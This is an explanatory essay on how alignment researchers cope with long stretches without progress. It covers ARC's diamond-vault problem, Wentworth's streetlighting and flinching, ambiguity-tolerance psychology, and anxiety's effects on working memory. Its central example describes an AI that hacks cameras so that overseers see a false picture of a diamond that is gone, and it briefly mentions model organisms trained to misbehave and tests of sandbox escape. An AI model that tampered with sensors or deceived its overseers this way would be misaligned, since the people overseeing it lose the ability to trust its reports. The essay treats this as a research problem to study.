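# Staying motivated and emotionally steady through long periods without progress in alignment research

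## What it means to be stuck on an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Companies that build large AI models work on it, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, change the training and test again. A smaller part is theoretical, such as working out how anyone could check the honesty of a system whose plans no human can follow. A capable person can work hard on a question like that for a year, have no results, and not know whether the year was wasted.

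A *stuck period* is a stretch of weeks to years in which a researcher puts real effort into a problem but produces no *units of progress* and sees no clear next step. A unit of progress is a concrete research result, such as a worked example, a counterexample, an algorithm or a measurement. A feeling of understanding the problem better does not count. A researcher has *traction* on a problem when at least one approach to it yields units of progress.

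Someone who proves one small lemma every two months, and knows which lemma to try next, is making progress, though slowly. Waiting for computer time or hunting a bug in the code can be maddening, but these are practical obstacles, and the person facing them knows what would end them.

A wrong direction is harder to recognize, because it can feel like steady learning or like a hard problem that needs more time. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, an essay by an ARC researcher who trained in physics, has an example of each. Early on, the author was convinced that mastering one piece of theory, the Sakai–Sugimoto model, would clear up every difficulty, but it never has. Later, a different problem nearly took up all the author's time in graduate school, until a lucky conversation with a postdoc ended the attempt. About four years after that, somebody else's solution showed that the author had not even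 been on the right track.

The same essay gives a reason why the diagnosis is so hard to make at the time. People working on a vaguely stated problem have trouble knowing whether they are making progress at all, and a junior researcher with ten weeks may be working on a problem that takes ten days or ten years. These are one person's recollections, and most of what anyone can say about stuck periods in alignment rests on similar first-person accounts, many of them from a handful of people at ARC. Nobody seems to have counted how often such periods happen or measured how long they last.

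### Theoretical research as a loop

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, wrote an account of theoretical work in 2022 that came mostly out of long conversations with Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation. Xu's target is the popular picture of theory, in which somebody sits in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. A theorist, Xu thinks, works much as an experimenter does: look at some data, form a hunch, state it exactly, try to refute it. The data are thought experiments, toy examples and calculations. When the goal is an algorithm, the work moves among four activities:

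1. Decide what should happen in real cases, in enough detail to judge a proposed solution.
2. Translate that into cases simple enough to work through by hand.
3. Propose a general algorithm that gets the simple cases right without treating any of them as special.
4. Search for a case in which the algorithm does something unwanted.

The researcher then repeats the steps with a clearer idea of what they want. In practice the four steps overlap, and Xu expects researchers to switch between them every day or two. The last step is usually the easiest, because failures are easy to find when the algorithm and the aim are both precise.

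Xu quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how the same process looks over years. Mathematicians solve a toy version of a big problem, extend the method to a few similar cases, and find that it depends on a property some cases lack. They then study the simplest case without that property, using a second method borrowed from another field. After many rounds they have several partial methods, and they conjecture that each case can be solved with one of them. That reduces the problem to a single key conjecture, which somebody proves with a new idea. Tao adds that many of the intermediate steps are significant publishable papers. A mathematician who is still a decade from the solution may therefore have published significant work along the way.

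Xu's own examples come from *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show under each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let it disappear and feed the cameras a false picture that looks equally good. Since the AI predicted the false picture correctly, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. The task is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the AI that uses that computation to answer questions like "is the diamond still there?"

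The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on easy scenes, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts what a human would believe after watching the footage. It gives the same answers as an honest reporter on every easy scene, so training doesn't favor either one. Christiano and colleagues then propose several ways to get better training data, each of which handles the previous counterexample but fails on a new one. The first is to have a person do the tampering and label the result, the second is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world, and the third is to have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best.

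After the last of these, they ask in a heading whether they are now stuck, and answer that they aren't necessarily. By the definition above they were right, because every round had produced a written proposal and a written reason why it fails. A theorist gets stuck when there is no algorithm left to propose and no case that suggests one.

### Two cameras and one hack

A smaller example of Xu's shows how that can happen. Let *d* mean that the diamond is present, and let *hx* and *hy* mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y. A camera shows a diamond if there is one, or if someone has hacked it:

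x = d OR hx  
y = d OR hy

As long as the two hacks are separate events, *d* is the only thing that affects both cameras. A researcher can therefore look inside the AI's model for whatever explains both pictures and have the reporter report it. Now suppose a single event *h* hacks both cameras, so x = d OR h and y = d OR h.

| Diamond present (d) | Cameras hacked (h) | Camera x shows | Camera y shows |
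|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | diamond | diamond |
| no | yes | diamond | diamond |
| yes | yes | diamond | diamond |
| no | no | no diamond | no diamond |

Any rule that bases its verdict on the two readings must give the same verdict in the first two rows, because the readings are the same. That verdict is wrong in the second row if it is "present" and wrong in the first if it is "absent". More computing power does not change this, and neither does a third camera controlled by the same hack, since it only adds another identical column. Someone who believes that hacks are rare can guess "present" and will usually be right, but the guess rests on that belief, which cannot be checked against the readings. The belief is shaky in the vault case, since a search for plans with good-looking footage will turn up hacks whenever they are easier than real security.

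Looking inside the AI does not help either if these two formulas are all it contains. Swapping *d* and *h* leaves the formulas unchanged, so only the researcher's labels show which variable stands for the diamond and which for the hack. Xu notes the symmetry and asks what structure the simplified model is missing.

Another variant on Xu's list shows what an answer might look like. Suppose an object can block the lens of camera x (call this *ox*), but a hacked feed still shows a diamond when the lens is blocked: x = (d AND NOT ox) OR h. The diamond and the hack now have different roles in the formula, so covering the lens is a test, and if the diamond stays on the screen, the picture is false. But a more careful hacker can make the false picture disappear too when something covers the lens. Then x = (d OR h) AND NOT ox, and the diamond and the hack are interchangeable again. The blocked lens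 therefore doesn't settle the problem, and Xu lists it only as a further case to consider.

Finding that the toy problem is impossible to solve is progress, but the researcher then has to look for the structure it is missing. That structure might lie in how hacks unfold over time, in how the AI came to represent diamonds during training, or in some physical fact that the toy problem leaves out. It might also not exist. Xu suggests asking what the real case has that the toy problem lacks, much as one might ask why people can quickly solve many instances of problems that are intractable in general. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't give the researcher a place to start.

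ARC's history with the diamond gives an idea of the timescale. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason yet to think they were stuck, and they expected to be much closer by the end of 2022 to solving the problem or at least understanding what makes it difficult. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* then recast the problem as one of noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives only its author's personal view, reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold, though many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic about it.

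ARC moved its effort to other questions, and some of those went well, so this is not a clean example of being stuck for four years. The same author describes how, within a few months, handling realistic data went from a problem ARC did not know how to approach to a list of bounded technical questions that nobody had got round to. Progress can therefore come quickly, and it can come on one question while a related question remains stuck.

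### Why such periods run long in alignment

Tao's mathematician works in a field where people know what counts as a solution. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers mostly lack that knowledge. The paper is mainly about using AI agents to do alignment research, but the difficulty it describes applies to human researchers too. People who try to make models more capable can usually measure what they are after. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed system will take a harmful action its makers did not intend, and nobody can safely deploy a very capable system to find out.

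Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, signals read from inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker and safer models. They then have to judge what a good score on a stand-in implies for the real thing, and Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such matters is often systematically flawed. They even say that most of the alignment literature could be right or wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell. They argue this from the structure of the problem and the history of science, and did not measure how alignment papers have held up.

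The lack of a yardstick for progress shows in how people estimate how far along the field is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years spent on alignment with those behind the steam engine and the Apollo programme, and gives a guess of 10–20% for how much of the work is done. Person-years measure effort rather than results, so a researcher with nothing to show for a year's work still adds one to the total.

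Feedback is also weak because of the kind of question being asked. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and they have a good record of doing so. They can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, only by thinking about it, and their record of agreement and clear progress there is much poorer. Carlsmith counts a good deal of alignment research as normal science and some of it as conceptual research.

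The camera problem is partly mathematical and partly conceptual. No rule can separate the first two rows of the table, and anyone can check this in a minute. But a theorist can be certain of the mathematics and still have no way to settle whether the table captures what matters about real AI systems.

Xu grants that the shortage of real-world feedback makes theory harder than experiment, but thinks that a theorist who keeps to exact examples gets enough feedback to expect steady progress. ARC's current work gives that view some support. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings. In the discussion under the post, he says that ARC cannot yet do this fully even for the simplest networks, and that ARC can clearly tell the job is unfinished because it has a fairly precise idea of what "explain" means. That precision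 is useful, since a researcher with a vaguer target might have stopped there and called it a success.

Even a clear result may not settle much, because alignment researchers disagree about which questions are worth answering. The field is *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning its members do not yet agree on questions, methods or what would count as an answer. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt writes after about a decade on those problems that newcomers cannot look them up, because no list exists. In the comments, tsvibt adds that the best current work barely deserves to be called alignment research, and compares the field to ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. In this comparison, most of today's research is like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon, and the more abstract theory is like mathematics that might grow into calculus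 after a very long time. tsvibt says the advice comes without evidence or any claim to consensus.

Others hold nearly the opposite view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety, believing that current strategies were good enough and that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, tells the same publication that the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

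AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found in 2024 that alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, though the survey is now old and gives only a rough idea of the general mood. Somebody stuck on the two cameras cannot rely on colleagues to say whether the problem deserves another year, because one will call it central and the next will call it a distraction. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that many people respond by drifting towards easier problems.

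Unlike a theorist, an experimenter who has run out of ideas can usually still repeat a test on a larger model, with different training data, or with one ingredient removed. Some alignment researchers build *model organisms*, models that they deliberately train to misbehave in a known way, so that they can test a proposed remedy. Evan Hubinger, who leads another Anthropic team, tells Transformer that these provide "a testing ground for iteration". Experiments often fail, and experimenters have bad months too, but a failed experiment usually produces a measurement and suggests a change to make.

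Experimenters face a different problem. They can collect results for years and still have to make the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues describe, about what those results imply for systems much stronger than the ones they tested. An experimenter whose stand-in turns out to be poor was never stuck in the sense used here, because they kept getting results, but they were working in the wrong direction.

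## Tolerating ambiguity and avoiding the hard question

A theorist who has worked through the two-camera table has no obvious next step. Some people can keep thinking about a question for months without one. Others drift to a question that gives them something to do, sometimes so fast that they hardly notice. Psychologists have studied the general ability to tolerate ambiguity since the 1940s, mostly with questionnaires. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is about this drifting and draws on his observations of the field and his guesses about what other researchers are thinking.

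### Three ways to dislike an open question

*Tolerance of ambiguity* is the ability to keep working on an unclear situation without rushing to make it clear. *Coping with failures* (2025) quotes the psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik, who wrote in 1949 that people who lack it resort to black-and-white solutions and reach "premature closure", "often at the neglect of reality". Stanley Budner built a questionnaire on the idea in 1962. According to *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale*, a reference page from the UBC Sauder business school, he counted a situation as ambiguous when it offers too few cues for anyone to structure or categorise it adequately. One of the questionnaire's 16 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, is that an expert without a definite answer "probably doesn't know too much". An alignment researcher who agreed would have to doubt the expertise of almost all their colleagues, because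 few have definite answers.

*Intolerance of uncertainty* comes from research on worry. Mark Freeston and colleagues published a 27-item questionnaire in 1994, and Nicholas Carleton and colleagues cut it to 12 items in 2007. Little was lost, since the short version correlates with the original at 0.96, according to *Childhood behavioral inhibition and attachment*. In *Latent class analysis of indicators of intolerance of uncertainty*, Boelen and Lenferink (2018) distinguish two sides of the trait. The prospective side is distress about what may happen ("Unforeseen events upset me greatly"), and the inhibitory side is freezing up ("The smallest doubt can stop me from acting"). Another inhibitory item, quoted in *Putative risk and resiliency factors among Royal Canadian Mounted Police cadets*, is "I must get away from all uncertain situations."

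*Need for closure*, as Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described it in 1996, is the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, over continued confusion. A person with a strong need for closure seizes on the first workable answer and holds on to it. One statement on the questionnaire that measures this need is that the person would rather hear bad news than stay uncertain. According to Kruglanski and Webster, circumstances such as time pressure can also raise the need.

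The three are fairly easy to tell apart in a researcher stuck on the two cameras. Someone with a low tolerance of ambiguity finds the muddle on the whiteboard unpleasant now, whatever comes of it. Someone with a high intolerance of uncertainty worries about what may follow, such as a wasted year or a grant running out, and perhaps doubts so much which calculation to try that they never start one. Someone with a high need for closure decides that hacks are rare, writes "present" as the answer and stops looking. This last researcher may not be unhappy at all, and may even be happier than their colleagues.

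In the research literature, the traits overlap a good deal. Rautu (2018), in *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits*, counts them among the numerous traits of this kind that psychologists have proposed over some 70 years. *Psychometric Properties of Two Independent Measures Evaluating Uncertainty and Ambiguity* (2023) points out that anxiety researchers had used "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" interchangeably without comparing the two scales directly. Even a single scale can measure several things. When 239 university students filled in the uncertainty questionnaire for *Intolerance of uncertainty* (2008), wanting the world to be predictable and becoming paralysed when it isn't came out as separate dimensions.

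### What the psychology supports

*Navigating the Spectrum of Conventionality* (2023) gives a plausible explanation of why tolerance of ambiguity should help with creative work. In its model, creative thinking leads away from the conventional, which is uncomfortable, and people who tolerate ambiguity badly are drawn back to familiar categories, where they see only the usual use of a tool or an idea. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it.

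Research on disappointed expectations comes closer to the situation of a researcher whose approach has just failed. People can revise the expectation, work harder to make it come true, or explain the bad result away. *Coping with failures* summarises earlier studies of how need for closure affects this choice. In some of them, a high need for closure went with more revising and working harder, while in another it went with more working harder and explaining away. Revising and explaining away are nearly opposite reactions to a failed alignment proposal, so a mentor who knows that somebody hates open questions still can't tell whether that person will drop an idea too early or cling to it.

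The most useful experiment tested whether tolerance of ambiguity is fixed. In *Is ambiguity tolerance malleable?* (2015), Endres, Camp and Milner had 306 students complete an end-of-semester assessment of their management skills under low, moderate or high ambiguity. Afterwards, students in the low and moderate conditions reported more tolerance of ambiguity than those in the high condition. Their confidence in their abilities had also risen more, and faculty rated them marginally higher. A separate group of 103 students who did not take the assessment scored about the same as the high-ambiguity group. Endres and colleagues think controlled access to structured information raised the students' tolerance.

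This evidence is thin because the students rated themselves soon after one task, and their scores do not show whether the difference lasted a week. Still, the scores suggest that having a way into a problem may make the remaining ambiguity easier to bear. People usually assume the reverse, that tolerating ambiguity helps somebody find a way in.

*Want-to, have-to, amotivation, grit, self-control, and tolerance ambiguity among university students* (2023) cites studies in which students who tolerated ambiguity better were also more motivated and engaged. These are mostly associations, and doing well may itself make students more relaxed about unclear material. None of this research followed people through months of effort without a result. The students worked on much shorter tasks that had answers, so the studies are only indirect evidence about a stuck theorist.

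### How a field can drift towards easy problems

Wentworth opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He uses *streetlighting* to mean working on a problem because it is easy, instead of working on the one that matters. He assumes that most people in AI safety are doing this, and he refers readers who disagree to earlier essays rather than trying to convince them. His explanation therefore starts from a premise that many of his readers don't accept.

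His first explanation needs nobody to think badly. Alice and Bob are new researchers with computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the diamond problem. She comes away with a much better grasp of why it is hard, sees correctly that she has no traction, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He has some small but tangible results and feels that he is getting somewhere, so he carries on, and his funders carry on paying him. Spelled out, the argument is:

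1. A few months on a hard problem usually yield nothing tangible, while a few months on an easy one usually yield something.
2. Anyone can see whether a researcher has results, but hardly anyone can measure whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. Researchers and funders therefore go by results. The Bobs stay, and the Alices change subject, burn out or lose their funding.
4. Over the years most of the field comes to work on easy problems, whatever those problems are worth.

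A similar filter can act on ideas. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy. One clever theorist thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, while another has views that, read loosely, leave some room for it. The company adopts a version of the second theorist's views that is even more favorable to racing.

The second premise has good support, since it is the missing yardstick that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The third has only testimony to support it. In the comments under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one researcher reports being much happier after giving up the "paper grind", and would have done so sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. Another worked on the hard version of the problem several times, for months at a stretch, alone and unfunded, and burned out each time. A commenter speaking for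 MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, would like some of its scholars to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants. Nobody seems to have counted the Alices, and doing so would be hard because someone who tried a hard problem for three months and left usually publishes nothing about it.

Wentworth also acknowledges that, on this model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The filter would operate the same way in a field where debate was the key to alignment and the diamond problem was a dead end. Wentworth separately believes that Bob has made no progress on anything important, and he marks this as his own view with "I would say".

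One critic considers this belief massively overconfident. The critic points out that no theorem rules out either research direction, and that people sometimes decide a method can't work because they stopped at the first apparent hurdle. On this view, Alice may have left too early and perhaps should have done what Bob is doing.

The researcher Leo Gao objects more generally that work leading to the solution of a hard problem often does not look like an attack on it. Gao recalls in the comments that specialists in language and vision spent years dismissing neural networks as shallow pattern matching that could not lead to real understanding. Many of the flaws they saw were real, but they were wrong to conclude that nobody was making progress. Gao also thinks most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway.

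Wentworth accepts that most work in every field is poor, but he complains that in alignment the poor work is also the work that spreads. Gao answers that this was also true of neural networks, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper on how such models improve with size. The two end up agreeing about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Wentworth thinks it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. They still disagree about most of the rest, so the premise Wentworth takes as given remains in dispute.

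### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because it works over months and he sees newcomers turn towards easy problems before any funder has had time to reward them. His example is Carol, who also starts on the diamond problem. She notices that tampering with the sensors can make a failure undetectable, which ruins the usual cycle of trying something and seeing what went wrong. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she is thinking about the core of the problem. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier.

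This is *flinching*: turning away from a hard question by reflex, before deciding whether to work on it. The reasons come afterwards, and Wentworth lists four common ones:

- Carol adds an assumption that makes the problem simpler, and says that it is impossible otherwise.
- She says that she isn't attempting the full problem, but that the easier version should help a little.
- She says that her work is for near-term AI, which will hopefully solve the harder problems.
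- She doesn't think about the connection at all, because the people around her treat the work as useful. Wentworth believes this is the most common case.

He sees little point in arguing with any of these, since a person who loses one reason will promptly find another.

One commenter asks whether this really happens, since people in the field earn respect for pointing out new and important difficulties. Someone replies "Yes, absolutely", and recalls that five years earlier people would say almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else. But those people had noticed the hard problem and weighed it against their other needs before choosing. Their behavior fits the selection model much better than it fits the idea of a reflex.

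Another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, reports that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things and only a few faced the hard problems. This is the closest the discussion comes to a count, but it doesn't show why people chose their work. Alice's filter, Carol's reflex and a sound judgement about priorities would all produce the same result.

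One teacher, who spends about ten hours at a time teaching people how to think, sometimes tries to bring on the blank wall deliberately. Students are told to think aloud, but they tend to go quiet when they reach the wall. To the teacher, the real mental work seems to happen during that silence. If so, it is normal to go blank for the first few seconds, and what matters is whether the person stays with the question for the next ten minutes.

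Reviewers who returned to the essay a year later were divided. One called it "armchair psychologizing" about the mental failings of people who disagree with the author. Another found the flinching model insightful but disagreed that good work requires confronting the problem directly, arguing that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment research by following their curiosity.

### The puzzle game

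To support the first of Carol's reasons, Wentworth cites a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in one attempt. He writes that the workshop "apparently reproduced this phenomenon very reliably". The game's rules are sentences made of word blocks on the board, which the player can push around. For instance, breaking up the sentence "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls. A player can therefore be certain that a rule makes a level impossible, even though they could change that rule.

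In the published instructions, *Exercise*, players pick a level they have never played, preferably one with a mechanic that is new to them. They plan the whole solution before touching the controls, estimate how likely the plan is to work, and consider what might surprise them. One participant, who runs a policy nonprofit, was still very stuck on a first level after two rounds of planning, but later solved a different level with a partner after one round. Another, who had played the game years before, found the same first level too easy. Several people in one group thought the exercise was artificial because a researcher would always play around with a problem before committing to a plan.

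This is weak evidence for flinching. Wentworth gives no number of participants and no rate, and his "apparently" suggests that he heard about the result second-hand. The game also differs from alignment in that its designer made sure every level has a solution. A player who says a level can't be solved without an extra assumption is therefore mistaken, while someone who says the same about the two cameras is correct and can prove it with two rows of the table.

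### Telling a flinch from a sensible simplification

Suppose Carol makes the problem solvable by assuming that hacks on the two cameras are always separate events. A mathematician like Tao would approve of her doing the easy case first, while Wentworth would recognise the first reason on his list. An observer couldn't tell whether she was working up to the hard question or avoiding it.

A researcher's stated reasons for working on a simpler problem won't show whether she is avoiding the hard one, since someone who simplified it in good faith would give the same reasons. For example, she might hope that near-term AI will do the harder research, a strategy that researchers defend and attack at length. Asking oneself about avoidance is useful, but it is a poor accusation to make against a colleague, because any defence she offers could be a rationalisation.

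The order of events is more informative, because on Wentworth's account people turn away within seconds and come up with reasons afterwards. If Carol's notes contain even a clumsy attempt at the case where one hack controls both cameras, and show where it failed, then she did not turn away by reflex. Her notes are better evidence than her memory, because people who rationalise usually believe their reasons.

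It also matters whether the assumption removes the difficulty. Shrinking the world to one diamond and two cameras keeps the difficulty and makes it easier to see, but assuming separate hacks removes the tampering that stopped Carol. That version may still be worth an afternoon as a warm-up, provided she has written down what she left out and when she will put it back.

In his exchange with Gao, Wentworth's own test is whether the work will still be relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem. Carol's method of reporting whatever explains both pictures fails this test when a single hack can control both cameras. The test is harder to apply to real research, where nobody knows what the rest of the solution looks like.

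Another commenter suggests checking whether avoiding a question about one plan also affects how someone judges other plans. Somebody attached to keeping a dangerous AI locked in a box may avoid the thought that an AI could be vastly more capable than people. They will then miss the flaw in a different plan, such as releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that misbehave. A deliberate simplification shouldn't affect their judgment of other plans in this way, because they know they are simplifying.

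Some people should leave, and those who openly decide to do so aren't avoiding the hard question. tsvibt, who thinks the hard problems matter most, would much rather a researcher say "I don't want to pay that really high price" than take a loosely related job and pretend that it addresses those problems.

### Would better-prepared people flinch less?

Wentworth's remedy is for researchers to have enough technical skill to see a way into a hard problem, which gives them less reason to avoid it. In his experience physicists often see one immediately, and he puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years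 of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field.

The account of recruitment fits the available figures badly. According to the commenter speaking for MATS, only about 20% of its scholars in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepts are working professionals. Student groups came last among the six main sources of applicants. MATS is one programme, and some applicants may have belonged to a club years earlier, but its admissions figures are stronger evidence than the impression behind the account.

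It is an open question whether physicists make progress on the hard problems. One commenter asks if anyone has checked, or if physicists just spend longer looking at the problems, and whether anything came of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model. Two physicists in the same discussion give opposite impressions. A doctoral student in field theory says they have no concrete ideas for alignment research but might start having some by working with somebody. A string theorist responds to hard problems by looking for an approach that nobody else is trying.

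The commenter aysja argues that work in a pre-paradigmatic field mostly requires a willingness to remain confused, and doubts that a physicist's kind of ability is what's missing. Einstein took about ten years to get from a first inkling to a theory, and spent weeks in what he called "psychic tension". Wentworth replies that he values physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them notice when an alignment problem resembles something they already know how to handle.

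If aysja is right, the field should look for people who can tolerate not seeing a way forward, whereas Wentworth's view implies looking for people who will see one. The experiment by Endres and colleagues slightly supports Wentworth's view, since students with more structure to work from reported more tolerance for ambiguity. But a management exercise is very different from the diamond problem, and a person could well need both abilities.

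### When vagueness becomes comfortable

Einstein is a risky model because the people who stayed confused for ten years and found nothing left no theory to be remembered for. Another commenter feels a strong pull to believe aysja and is wary for that reason. Einstein also wasn't isolated while he was confused. He sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and received more than 16,200.

Psychologists in Budner's tradition describe a tolerant person as one who finds ambiguous situations desirable, and such a person may feel no pressure to resolve them. The 2023 study of university students cites a finding that people with a moderate tolerance of ambiguity had better reading comprehension than those with high or low tolerance. This is a reason to doubt that more tolerance is always better, though the finding is a correlation and concerns reading rather than research.

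Within alignment, one critic of Wentworth who has watched the field guesses that sticking with doomed or irrelevant problems has done as much harm as streetlighting. The critic notes that theorists list different core problems, so most of them must be wrong about something, and that many of the leading research programmes of 2018 have not made much progress. Praise for facing the hard question can leave out the possibility that the person has picked the wrong one.

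Asking deep questions can even be a way of avoiding work. tsvibt warns newcomers against asking "Alignment to what?" as soon as someone explains a difficulty. The question is important and has no satisfactory answer, but people often ask it because the assumption it questions is the easiest to challenge, and because asking it spares them from hearing what the other person has learned.

A theorist could spend a year on the two cameras in this way, developing a richer vocabulary for the difference between a real diamond and an apparent one, and feel that the problem was slowly becoming clearer. The demand for units of progress is meant to catch this. If the new vocabulary doesn't change the verdict in any row of the table or lead to a case that the table leaves out, the theorist has made no progress and has only got used to the ambiguity.

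## How anxiety about AI risk affects thinking

Some people who work on hypothetical alignment problems, such as the two-camera problem with its imaginary diamond, think AI may well kill them and their families. A number theorist who is stuck can take the weekend off without that worry.

*Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) describes *anxiety* as an unpleasant state that people enter when something threatens them. It also quotes a more exact definition from two other psychologists, in which an anxious person "is unable to instigate a clear pattern of behavior" to remove the threat to a goal. This comes close to describing a stuck period in research. *State anxiety* is how anxious somebody feels now, and *trait anxiety* is how readily they become anxious. *Worry* is the part of anxiety that consists of thoughts, mostly about failure, other people's judgement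 and bad things to come.

### One probability, two states of mind

Suppose Dan and Erin share an office, have both been stuck on the two-camera problem since the spring, and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. Then the news site Axios publishes *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Erin reads it, talks about it over lunch and goes back to work. Dan reads it and the replies, then looks for newer stories every twenty minutes until he goes to bed, and does the same the next day.

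Dan and Erin have the same estimate, so it can't explain the difference between them. Erin can believe the risk is 30% and stay calm, much as a surgeon can know that three in ten patients die of an operation and still have steady hands. Dan would probably say, and mean it, that he checks the news because the risk is 30%. It would be more useful to ask him what headline would change his plans for tomorrow. If he can't think of one, he is checking to relieve a feeling that returns in about twenty minutes.

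Anxiety also differs from fear of a present threat. If an AI agent were deleting the office's files, fear would help Dan pull out the network cable quickly, but no such quick action would end the threat he reads about. He isn't in despair either, because a person in despair has concluded that nothing will help and has stopped looking, whereas Dan can't stop. Long anxiety might turn into despair, but hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and then debating probabilities won't do much for it.

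Erin's calm doesn't prove that she is thinking clearly. She may have faced the risk and accepted it, or she may avoid the thought as quickly as Carol avoided the diamond problem. And if Dan's job were to respond to AI incidents, checking the news would be part of his work. Someone who knew only their estimates and moods couldn't tell which of them was reasoning better about AI.

### How worry could get in the way

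People use *working memory* to hold a few things in mind while doing something with them. To see that covering the lens doesn't settle the camera problem, Dan has to keep the formula x = (d OR h) AND NOT ox in his head, swap *d* and *h*, and notice that nothing has changed. According to Eysenck and Calvo's 1992 theory, worry takes up some of the same limited space and also makes people try harder, because they want to escape the unpleasant state.

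The theory therefore separates *effectiveness*, the quality of the result, from *efficiency*, the quality of the result relative to the effort it took. Anxiety should harm efficiency more than effectiveness. Dan may fill as many pages of notes as Erin and get as much right, but he will need longer and go home more tired. If he cannot put in extra effort, the quality of his work will drop as well.

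According to the 2007 version of attentional control theory, people direct their attention partly by their goals and partly by whatever stands out around them, and anxiety shifts the balance towards whatever stands out. Eysenck and colleagues expect anxiety to do the most harm to *inhibition*, which includes ignoring distractions, and *shifting*, which means moving between tasks or ways of looking at something. They expect less harm to *updating*, the ability to replace old contents of working memory with new ones.

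Laboratory results on shifting may not apply directly to research. A typical test has people alternate between adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, while Xu's theorists have to move between proposing algorithms and attacking them. Someone who is a fraction of a second slow at the arithmetic task may still be perfectly able to drop a bad algorithm.

According to the theory, anxiety draws attention away from a task unless the task itself involves the threat. This exception matters for alignment. Someone testing whether a model will break out of its sandbox is already focused on what they fear, so having their attention drawn to danger might even help them. A theorist's task is harder to classify, because symbols like *d* and *h* aren't frightening but what they stand for might be. No experiment seems to have tested people on a problem of this kind.

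### How large the effect is

*The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* (Lukasik, Waris and colleagues, 2019) summarises Moran's meta-analysis of 177 samples, which found that more anxious people did worse on working memory tests (Hedges' *g* = −0.334). Hedges' *g* is the difference between groups in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen anxious person scores below a randomly chosen calmer one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result held for temporary and lasting anxiety, for patients and non-patients, and for several types of test.

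*Working Memory and Its Mediating Role* is a meta-analysis of mathematics anxiety, which is a little closer to a theorist's work. Across 66 samples and 16,589 people, the correlation between mathematics anxiety and working memory was −0.168, and among university students it was about −0.20. The overall correlation accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in memory scores and is about as large as Moran's effect expressed as a correlation.

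Ordinary anxiety may matter even less. Lukasik and colleagues gave ten working memory tests to 503 American adults online and found correlations with current anxiety of −0.13 for spatial memory, −0.08 for verbal memory and −0.06 for a task that required constant updating. Only the spatial result was statistically significant. This fits poorly with the theory that verbal memory should suffer more because worry is mostly inner speech. The researchers concluded that working memory is "rather robust" against normal anxiety. However, they had excluded 159 people with more than mild symptoms of depression. This probably removed some of the most anxious people, so the result may not apply to a researcher in serious distress.

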